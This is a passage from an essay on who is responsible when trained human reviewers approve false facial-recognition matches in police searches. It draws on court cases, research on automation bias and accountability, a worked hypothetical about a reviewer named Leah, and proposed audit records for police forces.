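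A New Jersey appeals court took the opposite approach in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). Police in New York had supplied a possible match after a search in New Jersey failed, and two witnesses then picked Francisco Arteaga from photographs. The court ordered the prosecution to provide information about the software, its error rates, the images, the other candidates and the analyst's qualifications. It reasoned that the defence needed this to test how reliable the identification was and how thorough the investigation had been.

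In England and Wales, investigators must record and keep relevant material, and prosecutors must disclose anything that could reasonably weaken their case or help the defence. A candidate list with a second plausible face should meet that test. But disclosure depends on the investigator telling the prosecutor that the list exists, and an officer who thinks of a match only as intelligence, rather than as evidence, may not do so.

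### What an expert has to explain

An examiner who gives evidence comparing two faces presents her own opinion, so the court can question her about it. She should be able to say which features she compared, whether the image was good enough to show them, which differences she found and why she discounted them. She also needs to say how often she makes mistakes on similar images, which can't be learned from the software's error rate.

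The examiner should also disclose whether she knew the software's result, and explain that the defendant was selected because the search found that he resembled the person in the image. Without that information, a jury could mistake her opinion for a second, independent identification of him.

In American federal courts, the side calling an expert must show that the expert's opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and a reliable method, reliably applied. Judges can consider whether the method has been tested and what its error rate is. A brief by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL, 2026) in *Ohio v. Tolbert* cites research on how blur and low resolution affect errors for different demographic groups. An expert who relies on a poor-quality still image should expect questions about these effects.

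English courts accept more subjective evidence. In *R v Atkins* (2009), the Court of Appeal allowed a facial comparison expert to say how strongly the images supported a match, although no database showed how common the features were. The jury had to understand that the expert's opinion was based on experience, not statistics. A similarity score could easily obscure this, because jurors might mistake it for a measure of how common the features are.

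Operating the software does not by itself qualify a reviewer who made a quick check to give such evidence. She can describe what she did and what the screen showed, but she may be unable to explain why the algorithm scored one face higher than another. The supplier might be able to, if it is willing to reveal how its software works. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), another New Jersey appeals court ordered the supplier of a program for analysing mixed DNA samples to let the defence examine the program's source code under a confidentiality order. If prosecutors want to use a facial recognition score as evidence, defendants will have a strong argument for similar access.

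## Does training strengthen accountability or shift blame to the operator?

A trained reviewer who approves a false match cannot say that nobody told her the software makes mistakes. Supporters of training consider this a moral gain. Critics worry that the police force can use her training certificate to blame her for an error that its own software, deadlines and screen design helped cause. Whether she or the force must pay damages is a separate, legal question.

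Being accountable is also different from deserving blame. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) describes accountability as being prepared to explain one's actions to others. A reviewer may owe an innocent man a full explanation of why she approved the match, even if she did nothing wrong.

### What training adds to responsibility

Philosophers usually hold people responsible for a harm only if they had some control over it and understood enough about what they were doing. Kiener calls these the control condition and the epistemic condition in *AI and Responsibility*. Some scholars fear that AI creates "responsibility gaps", in which software contributes to a harm and nobody meets both conditions. Training can close part of such a gap by giving people the knowledge they lack. For example, a reviewer who mistakes a score of 0.98 for a 98%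 chance of guilt has an excuse if nobody taught her otherwise, but she loses that excuse once she has taken a good course.

A course also sets a standard for judging a reviewer's work. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a summary of experiments on blame, reports that some philosophers argue ordinary ideas of negligence and recklessness already cover most supposed gaps in accountability. Calling someone negligent requires saying what a careful person would have done. If the course taught reviewers to explain every visible difference between two faces, a supervisor can check whether they did. The suspect also benefits, because a trained reviewer can give him a fuller explanation than that the faces looked alike.

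The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for what they call meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond reliably to the reasons the people concerned would consider decisive. The second, tracing, requires that the system's behaviour be traceable to at least one person who understands its capabilities, limits and likely effects.

In a police search, the system includes the reviewer and the force's rules as well as the software. Evidence that the two images show the same person should decide whether a candidate is sent to the investigator. The search fails the tracking condition if a reviewer's doubts cannot stop a match from going forward, or if she approves more candidates when her unit is short of leads. Training can help her notice the right reasons, but the procedure determines whether those reasons affect the outcome.

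Training does more for tracing, which requires that a decision lead back to at least one person who knows when the software tends to fail and what may happen to the person identified. A trained reviewer can meet that requirement. But because one such person is enough, a police force could comply by training its most junior reviewer, even if the officers who chose the software and its threshold don't understand either of these things.

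*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets a more demanding test, under which an effective overseer needs enough power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over her own actions, and intentions that suit the role. The first three together are enough to make her morally responsible. Training mainly improves her access to information by teaching her what to look for. It can't give her the power to refuse a match, and it won't keep her attentive at the end of a long shift.

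### The nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage that followed. Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people blame someone who had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator, according to a summary of her idea by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

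The reviewer could easily become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure she had little control over. Her name is on the decision, while the manager who set her targets and the officer who chose the threshold may not appear in the case file. Not every blamed employee fits this description, though. Officer Jager in Reno had no policy or training to guide him when he arrested Jason Killinger, but he had more control than the people Elish described because he also explained away a valid driving licence.

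*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and finds two flaws. People often cannot do the oversight that the policies require. As a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and suppliers avoid answering for the harm. A government that would hesitate to buy error-prone software may buy it if promised that a person will check every result.

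Training can make that promise more convincing without making it true. Most trainees on the half-day course that Towler and colleagues tested believed they had improved, although they had not. A force that used such a course could show a certificate to a court or a journalist, and its reviewers could no longer blame their mistakes on a lack of training. But the reviewers would be no more skilled, so the innocent people on the force's candidate lists would be no safer.

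Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm before adopting it. The agency would have to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports any human check it relies on, and the public would have to review and approve that justification. A police force could provide evidence for its human check by testing its trained reviewers with known false matches, but not by counting training certificates.

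His criticism is strongest where a check adds little. It doesn't justify dropping human review from police searches, where even a mediocre reviewer prevents many wrong leads.

Both sides can also overlook the suspect. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that debates about oversight focus on the operator, when they should focus on whether the person being judged can understand and question the decision. Punishing a reviewer doesn't help that person unless someone also explains the mistake and corrects the record.

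### Does being held accountable make people check?

If accountability made operators check more carefully, it would protect suspects as well as assign blame. In the 1990s, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues at NASA began studying whether it does, using simulated flight tasks.

*Automation*, a report for NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment with 80 students. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. Over 100 events, the aid gave six wrong instructions and failed to report six events. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They missed an average of 2.44 of the unreported events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. Over all 100 events, the students with the aid still did better,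 with 89 correct responses against 84. Knowing that the aid could be wrong, which is what a basic course teaches, did not protect them from its errors.

*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether students did better when they expected to answer for their work. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions followed fewer wrong instructions and missed fewer unreported events. Accountability for other parts of the job, such as responding quickly, did not have the same effect. A police unit that counts reviews per hour is holding its staff accountable for speed, regardless of its policy on accuracy.

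Professionals may respond differently. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) found that telling airline pilots they were accountable had no significant effect. Pilots already know that they answer for their flying, so a reminder from an experimenter may add little. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found that people who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more. Conscientious people may also be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, in which case a police force could not produce the same behaviour by announcing a rule.

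Other results are mixed too. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but the difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their answers. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, which did not concern automation, having to justify a judgement only lowered people's confidence in it. A less confident reviewer may at least give the investigator a more guarded answer.

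Who people answer to also matters. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla warn in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people may decide less well when they try to anticipate what somebody else prefers. A reviewer who answers to detectives knows they want a name. Wilkins cites an earlier review that found accountability usually helps most when people learn of it before deciding and do not know what their audience thinks. By that standard, a disciplinary hearing after a wrongful arrest comes too late to improve the decision that caused it, and reviewers should know in advance that they will explain a sample of their decisions, including rejections, to someone with no stake in the cases.

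None of these experiments involved faces, and nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Wilkins found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation.

### Whom people blame

The online experiments in *In the loop, out of sync* tested whether people blame an operator less when she has less control. They used stories in which a hospital's AI system wrongly gave a patient low priority and the patient died. Participants rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

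The first experiment, with 260 people, varied whether the nurse approved every decision, stepped in only when necessary, or had no part once the system was running. Participants rated her very similarly in the first two versions and very differently in the third. If people react to facial recognition in the same way, they will blame an officer who watches several passport gates about as much as one who approves each traveller.

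The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions. When it did not, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible. The increases were modest, with the conditions accounting for only about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board. As Elish's theory predicts, participants noticed that the institution had failed but held the nurse, who was the nearest person, just as responsible.

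Training may add to the blame placed on the operator. Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) had people classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous with help from an AI app, then read about someone poisoned after the app made a mistake. In their second study, participants blamed those who seemed to have both a duty and the ability to prevent the poisoning. A training certificate suggests that an operator has both. To find out whether it increases blame, researchers would have to describe a trained and an untrained operator making the same mistake.

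Operators also judge themselves by the choices they seem to have. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten emergencies, the screen showed six possible actions, and an AI system left six, four, two or one of them available. Participants could also reject everything. The system always left the right action available in the first nine emergencies, but in the last one every action led to a crash.

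Participants with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Only the group with one action made significantly better decisions, so the restriction improved safety only when it also removed any real choice. Participants rejected every action in only about 3% of decisions when one was available and in fewer than 2% when they had more, probably because refusing could not save the drone.

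People who had a choice of actions felt responsible for the final crash, even though nobody could have prevented it. Some may have been thinking of earlier crashes that they had caused, which were more common when they had several options. Even so, an operator's willingness to accept blame is poor evidence that she had control. A "reject" button may make a reviewer feel responsible even if her supervisor reverses every rejection. Faas and colleagues call such options pseudo-choices and argue that they should not satisfy legal requirements for oversight.

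People may also blame the software itself. LMU's *People hold smart AI assistants responsible for outcomes* summarises an experiment in which participants saw AI assistants as more than tools for making recommendations. But software cannot explain an arrest or compensate anyone, so blaming it only helps the people who chose it.

### One false match, approved twice

Leah, a hypothetical reviewer, has passed a demanding course. In its final test she caught 27 of 30 false matches from her police force's own software, with no time limit and no scores on the screen. Months later she receives a still of a thief at a petrol station. The software's top candidate is an innocent man whose ear visibly differs from the thief's. Leah approves the match, and a detective arrests the man without looking for other evidence.

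In the first version, her unit expects a decision every two minutes, and the screen shows a score of 0.93 from the start. If she rejects a candidate, she must fill in a form and justify herself to a sergeant. She has no way to report that an image is too poor. She approves the man after 110 seconds without noticing the ear.

Leah knew how to find the difference, but her force took away the conditions in which she had shown she could. Her certificate is therefore evidence against the force, because its own test had shown what conditions she needed. She is still responsible for what she could control, and deserves blame if she noticed the difference in the ear and said nothing, or told the detective she was certain when she was not.

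In the second version, Leah can take as long as she needs, refuse the image or answer "cannot tell". The system shows her the score only after storing her judgement. She takes four minutes and records "same person" without mentioning the ear, although her course taught her to compare ears. Here she deserves a substantial share of the blame.

| Person | Two minutes, score visible | Time, authority to refuse, judgement recorded first |
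|---|---|---|
| Leah | Must explain her decision; little blame unless she hid a doubt | Must explain her decision; blame for skipping a check she knew how to make |
| Unit manager | Blame for the time limit and for making rejection harder than approval | Little blame, if the manager monitored the quality of reviews |
| Senior officer who approved the procedure | Blame for never testing reviewers under those conditions | Must explain the threshold and the errors that trained staff still miss |
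| Detective | Blame for an arrest without corroboration | The same |

An increase in Leah's blame does not reduce the detective's. Kiener argues that AI tends to produce an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, which would mean that several people can each be answerable for the same harm. An inquiry that finds one person at fault should therefore still check whether others are too.

Better conditions do not make every mistake blameworthy either. If the innocent man's ear had matched the thief's, and Leah had recorded every feature that the image showed, she would have made a false match without doing anything wrong. The error would have happened because a search of millions of faces had found an exceptionally close lookalike. If she had instead first answered "cannot tell" and changed it to "match" after seeing the score, she would have to explain the change, and the force would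 have to explain why it showed her the score.

### What a force must provide before it blames a reviewer

A police force can fairly blame a trained reviewer only if she had the skill, time and authority to do better. It should be able to prove this from records made before anyone knew the match was false.

| The force must provide | The logs should contain |
|---|---|
| Training that works with the software in use | Her results on known true and false matches |
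| Enough time | The time allowed for each review and the time she took |
| Authority to refuse | Each rejection or "cannot tell", and what her supervisor did next |
| A chance to judge independently | Her first answer, stored before the score appeared |
| Feedback | When she learned that an earlier answer was wrong |
| Clear duties | The instructions that applied that day, and when she received them |

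Rejecting a match should take no more work than approving one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort. The Tech Policy Press article *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that productivity targets and lack of time also turn careful checking into routine acceptance.

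Feedback is harder to supply. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with students. The tutors remained unsure whether their corrections made any difference, even after the researchers improved the interface. A reviewer who never hears what happened to the people she named is in a similar position. Somebody has to send her the outcome of the case, because a better interface alone won't supply it.

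### What agreements and overrides can prove

If a passport gate is right in 999 decisions out of 1,000, it has about a 37% chance of making no mistakes in the next 1,000, so an officer who never overrode it in that time may have had nothing to correct. But in a police search, the top candidate is usually innocent, so a reviewer who approved the top candidate in 50 consecutive searches would almost certainly have accepted false matches. Her supervisor should have noticed long before the fiftieth search, and shares the blame if nobody was monitoring her decisions.

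How often a reviewer is overridden can show whether they had real authority. If a reviewer rejected 20 candidate matches in a year and her sergeant passed 17 of them to detectives anyway, she had little. If the log contains no rejections by anyone in the unit, an inquiry should find out whether anyone tried to reject a match and what happened to them.

A force can also estimate how far its procedure was to blame. Suppose it plants 200 false matches and randomly assigns half to each of the two procedures in Leah's story. Its trained reviewers accept 30 of the 100 under the time limit and 12 of the 100 under the better procedure. The better procedure would then have prevented about 18 of the 30 errors, or 60%, with the same staff. This assumes that it never causes a reviewer to miss an error she would have caught under the time limit. With only 100 cases in each group, the true difference in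 acceptance rates could be from about 7 to 29 percentage points.

The estimate describes the unit rather than Leah's mistake, but a force with that result could not honestly call her the sole cause. The force would also need someone to read the logs, and few British forces could show that they had completed even the audits already required of them. Without such records, a force cannot show that its reviewer had a fair chance to catch the error, so it has weak grounds for blaming her.
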